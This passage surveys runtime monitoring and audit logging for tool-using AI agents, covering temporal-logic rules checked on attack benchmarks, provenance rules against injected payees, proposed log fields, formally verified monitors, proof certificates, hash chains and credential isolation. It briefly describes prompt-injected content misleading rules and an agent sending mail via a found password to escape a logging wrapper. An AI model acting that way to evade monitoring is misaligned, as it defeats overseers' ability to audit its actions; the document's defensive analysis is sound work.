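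The AgentDojo figures come from a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. AgentDojo provides undefended runs for 22 language models, and the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks, depending on the model. Current agents behave differently from these older ones, so the results are evidence about logs and monitors and do not show how often current agents would break the rules.

On STAC, MonPoly and three other monitors flagged the same 347 chains. One of the three was VeriMon, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, so an error in evaluating the formulas is unlikely. The 136 chains they missed ended in actions outside the five classes, such as a change to a calendar or a spam filter.

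Rules about the order and type of an agent's actions cannot catch most of the unsafe records in R-Judge. These records are harmful because of what a text says, for instance when an agent gives dangerous advice or reveals private information, and the actions themselves look normal. About 29% of the STAC cases also involve harm of this kind, and the rules can flag those only by flagging the act of sending the text.

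### Logs without approvals or times

None of AgentDojo's 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval. The team found approvals in only 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. If approved(*a*) is never true, the rule about destructive actions shrinks to

```
□ ∀a ¬destructive(a)
```

This formula means that the agent never destroys anything. A list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge.

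It also explains the many false alarms. An assistant for a bank customer has to move money even when no attacker is involved. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. On the travel tasks, where agents rarely move money or send data out, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the five rules could help people choose which runs to review, but are too imprecise to block actions.

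In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call. If the rule checks only the type of action, a legitimate step in the user's task may have triggered it, so the early alarm may not have been a useful warning.

The three benchmarks also record only the order of events, without real times, so they can't test a rule with a time limit. To show that MonPoly can handle such rules, the team wrote its own logs. In one of them, consent to an export lasts 24 hours, and MonPoly accepts an export 12 hours after the consent but rejects the same export after 48 hours. These logs show what the logic can express, but not how often such violations occur.

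An event missing from the log can cause a false alarm or hide a violation. A missing approval causes a false alarm, as the missing gamma reading did for the rover. If the log omits an unapproved deletion, the run passes because the rule is never applied to that deletion, and the error can't be detected from the log alone.

Adding an approval field to these benchmarks would not have been enough. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, and so cannot respond to a proposed action. STAC's users send 2.6 messages on average. The team searched those messages for permission and found clear examples in 39 chains, but only 3 came before the harmful step.

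Kekatos and colleagues looked at τ-bench, a collection of customer-service conversations about flights and retail orders. Its instructions require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes anything.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with permission from the user before the critical change | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

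In all 1,039 τ-bench runs with permission, the customer was replying to a message in which the agent made no tool call, so the customer was probably answering a proposal. Agents' logs can therefore contain approvals if the system gives people an opportunity to approve. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot show how many attacks the rules would catch with better data. None of its 26 tools is an approval tool either, so approvals appear only as ordinary sentences. Unless the log recorded each approval as a separate event, a checker would have to interpret a reply like "yes, go ahead" and work out which action it covers.

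*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which combines several monitors in one agent workflow, also reports that a monitor cannot enforce a rule about earlier approvals without receiving the approval history.

### Where a payee came from

Some useful rules do not need approvals. One of the team's rules allows a transfer only if the payee already appears in the account's records:

```
□ ∀p ( transfer(p) → ♦ known_payee(p) )
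```

Kekatos and colleagues call this a *provenance* rule because it depends on where a value came from. They compare two banking runs with the same three calls: the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier listed in the past transactions. In the attacked run, the account number appears only in the text of an email. The formula distinguishes the runs by comparing the payee with earlier events, which a rule that examines one call at a time cannot do.

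The team wrote a similar rule for emails to unknown contacts and compared both with the corresponding general rules. Each row below counts the alarms from one rule, so the rates are lower than for all five rules together.

| Tasks | Rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | every transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | transfers to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |
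| Office work | everything sent out | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work | emails to unknown contacts | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The improvement from 44% to 24% comes from only five of the 25 harmless banking runs. A larger sample of 700 harmless banking runs from many models supports it, with 75 fewer false alarms under the payee rule than under the general rule. The payee rule could not have added any false alarms, because it flags only some of the transfers that the general rule flags.

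Rules of this kind can also catch what the general rules miss. In one R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the five general rules raises an alarm, but a rule requiring consent before permanent access does. That rule raises no alarm if the log shows that the owner consented first.

An agent's log must link each result to the request it answers, so that the provenance rules can accept only values returned by the agent's own lookups. Content that an attacker can write misled a naive version of the rules in 94–99% of the runs they had flagged, and this restriction prevented that in every case tested. The stricter version flagged as many attacks and no more harmless runs. The two versions gave identical verdicts on logs without such interference, so an evaluation without an adversary could not have shown which one was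 sound. The stricter version does not protect against an attacker who controls the tool that the agent consults.

### From tool names to events

Before MonPoly can evaluate a formula, another program has to turn each tool call into an event such as *destructive* or *approved*. This program is an abstraction function like Tether's Isolate, but it only looks for keywords in the tool's name.

In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, asks for confirmation of a deletion and deletes the entry. The program drops the first two calls, because they only read data, and turns the others into approval(395) and destructive(395). The resulting trace satisfies the rule. The number 395 identifies the chain, not the deleted entry, so an approval of one action covers every later risky action in the same chain. This check is more lenient than the formula in the four-event example, which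 required an approval for the same file.

To measure the program's accuracy, Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand without looking at the monitoring results. The program gave 47 of them (87%) the correct main class. Ninety percent of the risky classes it assigned were correct, and it found 84% of the risky classes in the hand labels.

A small mistake in the keywords can have a large effect. The first version searched for acknowledgements using the letters "ack", which also occur in "Slack", so calls that invited someone to Slack or removed someone from it counted as approvals. Each of these 595 calls suppressed all later alarms in its run. After the correction, the share of successful attacks on Slack tasks that the rules flagged rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. A second monitor would not have revealed the error, because it would have read the same wrong events.

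The team also repeated the analysis with other ways of classifying the tools. Depending on the classification, it flagged 69.0% to 79.9% of successful AgentDojo attacks and 26.0% to 43.9% of harmless runs. The classification that caught the most attacks also raised the most false alarms.

### Twelve fields for every event

A log may describe one step in several entries, each recording only part of it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines what a reader can recover about a step as the union of the fields in all the entries that describe it. A rule can therefore be checked only if this union contains every field the rule mentions.

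Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event. They explain what some are for and only name the others, so several of the examples below are interpretations.

| Field | Kind of rule it makes checkable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | time limits | consent must be less than 24 hours old |
| actor | responsibility | an agent may not approve its own action |
| tool | lists of permitted tools | the agent may not use the shell |
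| action | types of action | every deletion needs some approval |
| object | rules about a particular thing | the approval must be for the same file |
| recipient | rules about destinations | money may go only to known payees |
| source | provenance | the payee must come from an account lookup |
| approval_id | approval of one particular action | one approval does not cover two transfers |
| session_id | what existed before the run | a trusted contact must predate the session |
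| state_before | conditions for an action | the door may open only while the alarm is off |
| state_after | effects of an action | approving a file must not also send it |
| trust_domain | reliability of a source | an outside message cannot establish a payee |

The three attack benchmarks record the tool and action and, for some runs, the object and recipient. They lack real timestamps, approval and session identifiers, both states, and the trust domain. If a log records the tool and action separately, the checker doesn't have to infer the type of action from a name, but someone still has to assign the type correctly.

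The two state fields matter most for a conformance check. They correspond to *s* and *s*⁺ in ModelPlex.

Such a check also needs the version of the policy in force and a record of whether the system carried out the call or blocked it, neither of which is on the list. Without the policy version, a verifier cannot recompute Tether's decisions. A blocked upload leaves the labels and files unchanged, so a checker that treated it as completed would wrongly report a violation.

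### What current formats record

OpenTelemetry is a vendor-neutral project that defines how software reports its own activity. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have identifiers for the agent and the conversation. Each tool result in the message history also carries the identifier of the call it answers, which is the link the stricter provenance rule needs. However, the conventions leave out the message history unless someone switches it on, and they have no attribute for approvals. The software company Axiom's guide to the conventions doesn't list one among its tool attributes either. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that the conventions were still in development and had changed in every recent release.

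Individual products can add what the conventions lack. Claude Code exports its data through OpenTelemetry, and Anthropic documents an event for every decision about whether a tool may run. The event records the time, a sequence number, the tool's name, the decision and its source, which may be a user, a setting or an automatic script. A verifier can therefore distinguish a person's approval from an automatic one. But Anthropic also states that Claude Code's traces hide the details of tool inputs by default, so someone who receives such a log may learn that a user approved a shell command but not which command.

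A log can leave out private data and still allow some checks if it records a *hash* of the data, a short fingerprint computed from it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes this for an agent's inputs and outputs. A verifier can then confirm that two inputs are identical, but cannot tell from the hash of a whole payment order whether its payee appeared in an earlier one. Checking the payee rule would require the log to include the payee itself or a separate hash of it.

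Sharif's format also requires every record to show whether the system wrote it before, during or after the action. A record written afterwards cannot prove that a permission check came first, so the draft requires agents to log refusals before execution. It also requires a field for the outcome, but makes a record of human intervention and a signature optional. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) has separate fields for the action the language model proposed, the policy's verdict and version, any human approval, and the command that ran. These fields supply both items missing from the twelve-field list. Another field records which agent delegated the task. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft, notes that existing audit records do not represent such delegation consistently.

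Recommendations differ on whether to log the language model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to record it, including plans that the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because it varies between models and raises privacy and contractual problems. A checker can test a policy about actions without the reasoning, but an investigator might need it to understand why an agent acted as it did.

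Estimates of the overhead also differ. Kekatos and colleagues argue that recording the twelve fields adds little, since the software that runs the agent already has the information when it calls a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes links between a value and its origins as the part of a log that takes the most resources to record and search at scale. Both may be right, because adding a field to one event is much easier than tracing a value through thousands of events and several agents.

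Two official logging standards cover AI systems in general, so a log that meets them need not contain the fields that a particular safety rule for agents requires. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard written to support the EU AI Act, groups events by purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations or monitoring a product after its release. Its international counterpart, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is meant for use with a risk management system. Smith (2026) wrote in *Two standards, one architecture* in June that neither was final, and ISO has since listed its standard as under publication.

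Neither OpenTelemetry's agent attributes nor Sharif's mandatory fields include the state before and after a step. A conformance checker using such a log has to compute the states itself, as in a replay of Tether's abstract actions. If the log omits an action that changed the state, every later state the checker computes may be wrong.

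## Certificates for the checker's verdict

A monitor usually reports its verdict as a single word, and "pass" looks the same whether or not the monitor worked correctly. There are three ways to justify trusting the verdict. Engineers can prove the monitor correct once. They can prove, each time they compile a monitor, that the compiled program does what its description requires. Or they can leave the monitor unverified and have it issue a proof with every verdict for a separate program to check. Each approach leaves a different *trusted base*, the unchecked parts that must work correctly.

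### One proof for the whole monitor

Schneider, Basin and colleagues built VeriMon by writing a version of MonPoly's algorithm in the proof assistant Isabelle and proving it correct there (*A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*). "Correct" means that the output agrees with a mathematical definition of when a formula is true at a given place in a log. The definition has one short clause per logical operator, so a person can review it.

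The algorithm is much harder to review. It reads the log one entry at a time, stores tables of values that may still matter, and sometimes must delay its verdict. Suppose every event A(*x*) must be followed by a matching event B one to two time units later. If A(*e*) occurs at time 1, the monitor cannot report a violation until it reads an entry with a time later than 3. The proof therefore uses an invariant of the monitor's state, which describes what the stored tables must contain after each entry.

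Isabelle exports the algorithm as an OCaml program, which replaces the core of MonPoly. The parsers that read the formula and the log remain unverified, so an error in them could make a correct core check the wrong formula. VeriMon also uses simpler data structures than the original MonPoly. On a formula with past and future operators, it processed roughly 4,000 events per second, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly.

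A verified monitor can also expose errors in other monitors. Schneider and colleagues ran random inputs through the verified monitor VeriMon and two unverified ones, MonPoly and DejaVu, and compared the results. In some corner cases, MonPoly and DejaVu each deviated from the standard definition of the logic. VeriMon's definitions and proofs took only about 3,000 lines of Isabelle.

### From a hybrid model to machine code

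VeriMon's proof covers the algorithm, but the OCaml compiler could still introduce an error. For physical controllers, *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the proof to the machine code. Its pipeline starts from a hybrid model already proved safe and uses ModelPlex to derive the monitors. It then generates a program that reads the sensors and gets a decision from an untrusted controller. If the decision fails the controller monitor, the program substitutes a safe one. If the next readings contradict the model's physics, the program leaves the control loop and reports a violation. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the program into machine code.

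The proofs about the model use real numbers, which a processor can only approximate. Near a limit, a rounding error could turn a failed test into a passed one. VeriPhy therefore uses *interval arithmetic*, which represents each number by a lower and an upper bound and rounds so that the true result always stays between them. The bounds are 32-bit integers. If one becomes too large to store, the program replaces it with infinity.

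A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. In the tank with *m* = 10 and ε = 2, a flow *f* respects the upper limit at level *x* if 2*f* + *x* ≤ 10. Suppose the level lies somewhere between 7.99 and 8.01:

| Chosen flow | Range of 2*f* + *x* | At most 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.79 to 9.81 | true |
| 1.0 | 9.99 to 10.01 | unknown |
| 1.1 | 10.19 to 10.21 | false |

Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle that whenever the interval calculation returns "true" or "false", exact arithmetic agrees, provided the intervals contain the true values. VeriPhy accepts a decision only if the interval result is "true", and uses the fallback if it is "unknown". A checker that examines finished records can likewise count "unknown" as a failure.

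The theorem about the final program assumes exact sensors, because each reading enters as an interval of zero width. Wider intervals could in principle represent sensor error. The physical monitor is still more tolerant than the tank's condition *F*. In the main example, a robot drives towards an obstacle. The monitor checks only that enough distance remains for the rest of the control cycle, so the robot need not follow the predicted path exactly.

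The team also did not want to rely on KeYmaera X alone for the original safety proof, so they made it export each proof in full and used Isabelle to verify a second program that rechecks it. The proofs in the paper have up to about 200,000 steps, and the team estimated that Isabelle would need days to check one. The compiled checker took 6.5 seconds to check the robot proof. It still accepts statements of pure arithmetic without proof, because verified methods for those were too slow.

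### A separate proof for each compilation

NASA engineers use the language Copilot to write monitors for experimental vehicles such as drones, and its compiler translates each monitor into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that tries to prove, after each compilation, that the C program behaves like the original monitor. This technique, called *translation validation*, leaves the compiler itself unverified. Proving a compiler correct can take a team several years, and the CopilotVerifier team had less time and a limited budget. They built the tool in just under a year.

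One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on below 18 °C and turns it off above 21 °C. In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless stream. The C program keeps only five of them in an array and overwrites the oldest at each step. The two programs are in corresponding states if the array, read from its current position, contains the same five values as the stream. CopilotVerifier proves three things:

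- The programs start in corresponding states.
- One step from any pair of corresponding states leads to another such pair.
- At each step, both programs switch the heating under the same conditions and with the same values.

By induction, the two programs agree at every step, a relationship called a *bisimulation*. For the thermostat, CopilotVerifier generates 5 small claims about the start and 44 about a step. Of those 44, 30 state that the program stays within the bounds of its array. An automatic solver decides each claim, but the induction that joins them is a written argument that the solver does not check.

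The team ran CopilotVerifier on Copilot's test examples and found several defects in the compiler, including unsafe memory access and incorrect C code. In one case, Copilot defined the sign of zero as 0, but the generated C program returned 1. A correctly written monitor that used this function could have given a wrong verdict. The developers have fixed all the reported defects. The team has since verified monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

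A proof can fail even when there is no defect. By default, CopilotVerifier checks only that both programs apply the same floating-point operations in the same order. If a monitor divides 150 by 255 and the C compiler calculates the quotient at compile time, the proof fails even though the results agree.

Another example reads from a two-element array using an index that alternates between 1 and 0. The index is always valid, but the proof about a step starts from an arbitrary state, where the index could have any value. The file program's safety condition failed to be inductive for the same reason. The user can supply the missing invariant, but CopilotVerifier then assumes it without proof, so a wrong invariant could invalidate the result.

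The proof also applies only to code compiled without optimization. Engineers who turn on optimization for the final version have to trust the C compiler, Clang, to preserve the program's behaviour. CopilotVerifier does not check whether the original monitor expresses the right requirement.

### A proof with each verdict

In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel present WhyMon, a monitor for the same logic as MonPoly. WhyMon justifies each verdict with a *proof tree*. It has no correctness proof, but they verified a checker for these trees in Isabelle. If the checker accepts a tree, the verdict is correct even if WhyMon contains errors.

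The idea goes back to *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. The supplier of a program includes a proof that the program is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof instead of trusting the supplier. Checking the proof is mechanical, even though finding it may be difficult. The proof covers all runs of the program, whereas a certificate from WhyMon covers one formula and one trace.

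An example is the rule that every deletion must have been approved earlier, applied to the four-event log from the discussion of MonPoly. In that log, draft.txt is approved at time 1 and deleted at time 2, and notes.txt is deleted at time 3 but approved only at time 4.

WhyMon evaluates the rule separately at each time, so the whole log passes only if the rule is true at all four. At time 3 it is false, and the tree gives the reason:

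```
∀a ( destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a) )                false at 3
└─ destructive(notes.txt) → ♦ approved(notes.txt)    false at 3
   ├─ destructive(notes.txt)                         true at 3
   └─ ♦ approved(notes.txt)                          false at 3
      ├─ approved(notes.txt)                         false at 1
      ├─ approved(notes.txt)                         false at 2
      └─ approved(notes.txt)                         false at 3
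```

One unapproved file is enough to make the rule false. To show that the rule is true at time 2, the tree has to cover every possible value of *a*, and there are infinitely many. WhyMon divides them into finitely many groups and gives one argument for each:

```
∀a ( destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a) )                true at 2
├─ a = draft.txt: the implication                    true at 2
│  └─ ♦ approved(a)                                  true at 2
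│     └─ approved(a)                                 true at 1
└─ every other a: the implication                    true at 2
   └─ destructive(a)                                 false at 2
```

This works because the log mentions only finitely many values, so the same argument applies to all the others. It would not work for formulas that compare two variables, so WhyMon does not support such comparisons. This excludes a rule that two *different* people must approve a deletion.

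The checker receives the trace, the formula and the tree. It works through the tree and applies a fixed test at each node:

| Node | What the checker tests |
|---|---|
| "for every *a*", true | The groups cover all values, and the argument for each group is valid for every value in it. |
| "for every *a*", false | The argument is valid for the one value the tree names. |
| implication, true | Either the right side is true or the left side is false. |
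| implication, false | The left side is true and the right side is false, both at the same time. |
| ♦, true | The earlier event is not later than the node's own time and meets any time limit. |
| ♦, false | The branches cover every relevant entry up to this one, without a gap. |
| single event | The log entry contains the event, or does not, as the tree claims. |

Suppose a faulty or dishonest monitor reports that the rule is true at time 3. Its tree has to account for the deletion of notes.txt, and the checker rejects each attempt. If the tree places an approval of notes.txt at time 1, the check fails because the entry at time 1 contains only an approval of draft.txt. If the tree uses the real approval at time 4, the check fails because 4 is later than 3. If the tree says there was no deletion at time 3, the check fails because the entry at time 3 records one.

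A certificate for a false alarm also fails. A tree meant to prove that nobody had approved draft.txt by time 2 must have branches for times 1 and 2. The branch for time 1 contradicts the log, and omitting it leaves a gap.

Lima and colleagues proved in Isabelle that a formula is true at a given point in the log exactly when a valid tree for "true" exists there, and likewise for "false". The checker therefore cannot accept a tree for a wrong verdict, however the monitor built it.

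People can also read the trees to see why the rule held. At times 1 and 4, it held only because nobody deleted anything. If every tree for a long log shows the same reason, the rule was never tested, and deletions may be missing from the log.

### The cost of producing and checking certificates

Lima and colleagues tested WhyMon on a log with about five million entries from a Nokia data-collection project. The rule required data deleted from one database to be deleted from another within a minute. WhyMon took 17 minutes and 51 seconds and found two violations. MonPoly took 1 minute and 10 seconds with an equivalent formula, so certificates made monitoring about 15 times slower. WhyMon does more work than MonPoly because it returns a proof for every combination of values, including those that satisfy the rule.

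The paper gives no separate time for the checker. Lima, Herasimau and colleagues built WhyMon's predecessor, Explanator2, for a simpler logic without data values. They report in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* that switching on the verified checks slows the tool down, but they give no figure either. Explanator2 was about as fast as most competing monitors on formulas about the past, but it needed more memory than the others.

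Certificates can be very large. A deletion with an earlier approval needs only one branch, which points to the approval. A violation needs a branch for every earlier entry, so a violation at the end of a million-entry log would need a million branches. Explanator2 always produces a smallest possible proof, but even that may contain the entire trace.

Certificates did not reduce the verification effort here either. WhyMon's checker required 6,400 lines of Isabelle, compared with about 3,000 for all of VeriMon, although the two tools support different formulas. Certificates do let programmers change WhyMon's 4,500 lines of unverified code without redoing any proof, as long as the tree format stays the same.

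Certificates could help more when logs are incomplete. When a log gives only event names, TLC may have to explore millions of states to find a matching run, but that run could serve as the certificate. A checker would only have to confirm that the run starts in an initial state, that the model permits each step, and that the states agree with the log. It would not have to trust TLC's search. A failed check has no such short certificate because it has to rule out every possible run.

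Certificates add little when a log contains every state, because evaluating the tank's condition *F* again takes about as much work as checking a proof that somebody else evaluated it.

### Lean certificates for an agent's actions

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, applies the idea to agents. An *action certificate* in Lean contains an action, the state before it and the state after it, together with three proofs:

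- The earlier state satisfies the action's precondition.
- The two states satisfy the action's postcondition.
- A function called `execute` turns the earlier state into the later one.

A *trajectory certificate* is a list of action certificates with a further proof that each action starts in the state where the previous one ended. For the file program, such a list could look like this:

| Action | Precondition | State before | State after |
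|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | none | nothing true | *approved* |
| Queue | *approved* | *approved* | *approved*, *queued* |
| Send | *queued* | *approved*, *queued* | *approved*, *queued*, *sent* |

If someone removed the second row to hide how the file came to be queued, the remaining rows would no longer connect, and Lean would reject the list. But removing the first row would leave a valid list that begins with the file already approved. The paper's outline sets no condition on the first state, so a verifier has to test that state separately, as with ModelPlex.

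The compiled Lean code includes these definitions, a theorem that every action in a trajectory meets its own conditions, and a three-step example with a counter. A requirement on the whole run, such as *if sent, then approved*, also needs an inductive invariant that the conditions preserve. The paper only sketches extensions for parallel actions, agents that cannot observe the full state, and rules about order, such as "confirm before destructive action". A summary record meant to accompany each answer from an AI system exists only as a specification.

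The theorem about trajectories uses no axioms, not even the standard ones that most Lean proofs rely on. Koomullil points out that this rules out hidden mathematical assumptions but does not show that the conditions are the right ones. Checking each basic type of certificate takes less than a second on a laptop, by the paper's rough measurements.

An experiment with an agent in a test file system shows how much depends on the conditions. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions into the agent's runs, such as reading a password file or deleting another user's data.

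| Safeguard | Unsafe actions blocked | Harmless destructive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| list of forbidden patterns | 5 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| Lean-checked conditions | 12 of 18 | 0 of 6 |

Koomullil had set a target of 95% in advance, but the result was 67%. Five of the six actions that got through were deletions, which the policy allowed up to a limit of five. The sixth moved a recently changed file, and the condition for moving files did not depend on a file's age. All six met the stated conditions, so the gate worked as designed and the policy was incomplete. The experiment used few tasks and hand-picked attacks, so it is weak evidence of how often such gaps occur in practice.

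The third proof is also limited to a modelled execution, because `execute` is a function in Lean. Suppose the model assumes that moving a file leaves all other files unchanged, but the real command overwrites any file that already has the new name. The certificate remains valid even when a file has been overwritten. To rule this out, a verifier needs evidence from the real system, such as a record of its state after each action.

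### Certifying a trace before it runs

In *No Certificate, No Execution*, Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026) propose that an agent submit its whole intended trace, with supporting evidence and approvals, before it acts. A separate certifier then issues a certificate, rejects the trace or refers it to someone else, such as a human reviewer. The certifier has to see the whole trace because individually allowed actions can break a rule together. For example, six queries to a protected database may each look acceptable in isolation but together exceed a policy's limit of five.

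The proposal rests on four assumptions, which the paper calls axioms:

1. A policy determines which traces are permissible.
2. The certifier approves only permissible traces.
3. The system executes only certified traces.
4. The actual run conforms to the certified trace, or the system halts, undoes its actions or asks for help before anything irreversible happens. Any run that conforms to a permissible trace is itself permissible.

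Liu Yanglet and colleagues derive from the first three assumptions that every trace submitted for execution is permissible. Adding the fourth extends this result to every completed run. Both proofs take a few lines because the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. ModelPlex has to prove that steps which pass its monitor form a run of the safe model, whereas here the corresponding claim is the second half of the fourth assumption.

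The paper's listed contributions are definitions, an architecture, measures for evaluating certifiers and a research agenda, but not a working certifier. A certifier would be difficult to build for agents whose next action depends on what they read, since a fixed list of actions cannot cover every reply. Soteria is a working system that similarly divides approval from monitoring. It verifies a plan with branches before the run, then checks each call during it.

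### What each approach leaves on trust

These approaches all take the requirement as given, and none establishes that the trace is genuine. The table lists what else must be correct. It includes the compiler and Isabelle's code generator for VeriMon and WhyMon because both tools run as exported OCaml programs.

| Approach | What the proof covers | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| VeriMon | the monitoring algorithm | Isabelle and its code generator, the OCaml compiler, the parsers for formulas and logs |
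| VeriPhy | the path from the safety theorem to machine code | the cores of two proof assistants and a partly manual translation between them, the arithmetic solver, the proof parser, the sensor and actuator software, the separation of the untrusted controller's memory |
| CopilotVerifier | the match between one monitor and its C program | the solver, Clang, the formal descriptions of Copilot and of compiled C, any invariants the user supplies, the code that responds to alarms |
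| WhyMon with its checker | each individual verdict | Isabelle and its code generator, the OCaml compiler, the parsers for formulas and logs |
| Lean trajectory certificate | the conditions on each modelled action and the links between actions | Lean's kernel, the model of the state and of each action's effects, the match between modelled and real execution |
| Certification before execution | the permissibility of completed runs, under the four assumptions | the certifier, the component that enforces its decisions, the conformance check |

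VeriMon and WhyMon's checker have the same entries in the last column, so a certificate does not by itself reduce the trusted base below that of a verified monitor. An outsider who distrusts the operator's monitor can either run VeriMon or check WhyMon's certificates against the trace. Both options require the full trace.

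## Evidence that the trace records what was executed

VeriMon and WhyMon's checker do not verify that the trace records what was executed. If an operator can edit the trace, or an agent can act without leaving an entry, a verdict that is correct for the trace is still weak evidence of what happened.

A trace is reliable only if nobody has altered its entries, no entry is missing, and each entry matches a real event. The file program's record would fail the first requirement if, for example, someone later changed the file name in the approval. It would fail the second if the program sent another file that nobody logged, and the third if the logger wrote *Approve* when no person had approved anything.

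### Hash chains and signatures

The hashes that can stand in for private data in a log can also expose later edits to it. The hash function must be *collision-resistant*, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain for one file, with invented four-character hashes in place of real ones, which usually have 64:

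| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve report.txt | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Queue report.txt | 7c1e | a940 |
| 3 | Send report.txt | a940 | 03bd |

If the operator changes the file name in entry 1, the entry's hash becomes, say, 52f0, which no longer matches the 7c1e stored in entry 2. The operator can replace the hash stored in entry 2, but that changes entry 2's own hash, so entry 3 must be updated too. The rewritten chain is consistent but ends in a new hash. Anyone who received the original final hash, 03bd, will notice the change, but someone who first sees the log after the rewrite will not.

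A *digital signature* makes rewriting harder. The holder of a secret key computes the signature from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. If the logger signs every entry, the operator cannot rewrite the chain unless they hold the secret key. Signatures don't reveal entries deleted from the end of the chain, however. If entry 3 is deleted, the first two entries still form a valid signed chain, and only someone who knows the latest hash or the number of entries can tell that one is missing.

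Neither technique detects an action that the logger did not record. If the program sends payroll.txt over a connection that the logger does not monitor, the chain above stays valid. A false approval also passes, because the chain protects whatever the logger wrote.

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, applies signatures to an agent's tool calls. A wrapper between the agent and its tools hashes the arguments of each call, forwards the call and hashes the result. A separate service then signs a *receipt* containing the tool's name, both hashes and the time. In 150 test episodes, this added less than 6.5% to the running time, and the receipts were enough to reconstruct every action in 85% of the episodes. These measurements are only a rough guide, because the false-alarm rate is under 7% in the paper's text but 9% in its results table.

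Gupta argues that the agent cannot act undetected, because every valid tool call must pass through the wrapper. This argument holds only if the agent has no other way to act. An agent that can run shell commands and finds a mail password in a configuration file can send an email without generating a receipt.

### Giving the credentials to one component

*Complete mediation* means that no action can execute without passing through a checkpoint. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) points out that even a correct permission check cannot stop an action that reaches the executing component by a path that avoids the check. It also warns that permitting an action is not evidence that it took effect, since a system can allow an action and then fail to carry it out.

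One way to get complete mediation is to give the agent's own process no passwords, access keys or open network connections, so that it can only ask another component to act. If that component must also log each action, no action can occur without a log entry. The protocol in *OpenKedge* (2026) permits execution only if the execution produces a log entry linked to the approved request.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, turn the same principle into a design with a theorem about its records. Four components divide the work:

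- The *Planner*, which contains the language model, proposes actions. Nothing in the design relies on its good behaviour.
- The *Gateway* allows or denies each proposal and signs the decision.
- The *Effector* carries out what the Gateway allowed. It alone holds the credentials for making lasting changes.
- The *Recorder* adds events to a signed hash chain.

Before the run, a *contract* fixes the agent's permitted capabilities, the version of the policy and the period for which both are valid. A validator later tests five conditions on the record:

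1. The run begins with a signed permission under a valid contract that nobody has revoked.
2. Every effect refers to an earlier signed Gateway decision that covers it.
3. No effect follows from a denied request.
4. The hash chain, the Recorder's signatures and the sequence numbers are correct.
5. The stored inputs, software versions and tool descriptions match the hashes in the events.

In one example, an agent is allowed to look up share prices but not to trade. If it tries to place an order, the Gateway denies the request, and a recorded trade that follows from that request would violate condition 3. If someone later replaces the price data in the record, condition 4 or 5 fails.

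All five conditions concern the record, whereas an outsider cares about the run. Rhodes and Kang connect the two with a bound on the probability that an attacker obtains a valid record of a run that broke the rules. In simplified form it is

```
P(forged signature) + P(hash collision) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock
```

Here ε_tc is the probability that a real effect left no entry, ε_dep the probability that a step used an undeclared input, and ε_clock the probability of a clock fault. Good cryptography makes the first two terms negligible. The other three depend on how carefully the operator runs the system, and the paper does not estimate them. If ε_tc were 1%, the bound could not fall below 1%, however strong the signatures were. The theorem also assumes that nobody has compromised the Gateway's or the Recorder's signing key.

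### The lemma on trace completeness

Rhodes and Kang derive the absence of missing entries from four premises:

1. Only the Effector's credentials can commit a lasting change within a declared boundary, such as a particular database.
2. Before committing a change, the Effector must send an event to the Recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgment.
3. No other credentials can commit such a change.
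4. Nobody has compromised the Recorder's signing key.

The premises imply that every lasting change within the boundary has an entry that the Recorder sealed before the change took effect. Any such change went through the Effector (premises 1 and 3), the Effector first obtained an acknowledgment (premise 2), and that acknowledgment was genuine (premise 4).

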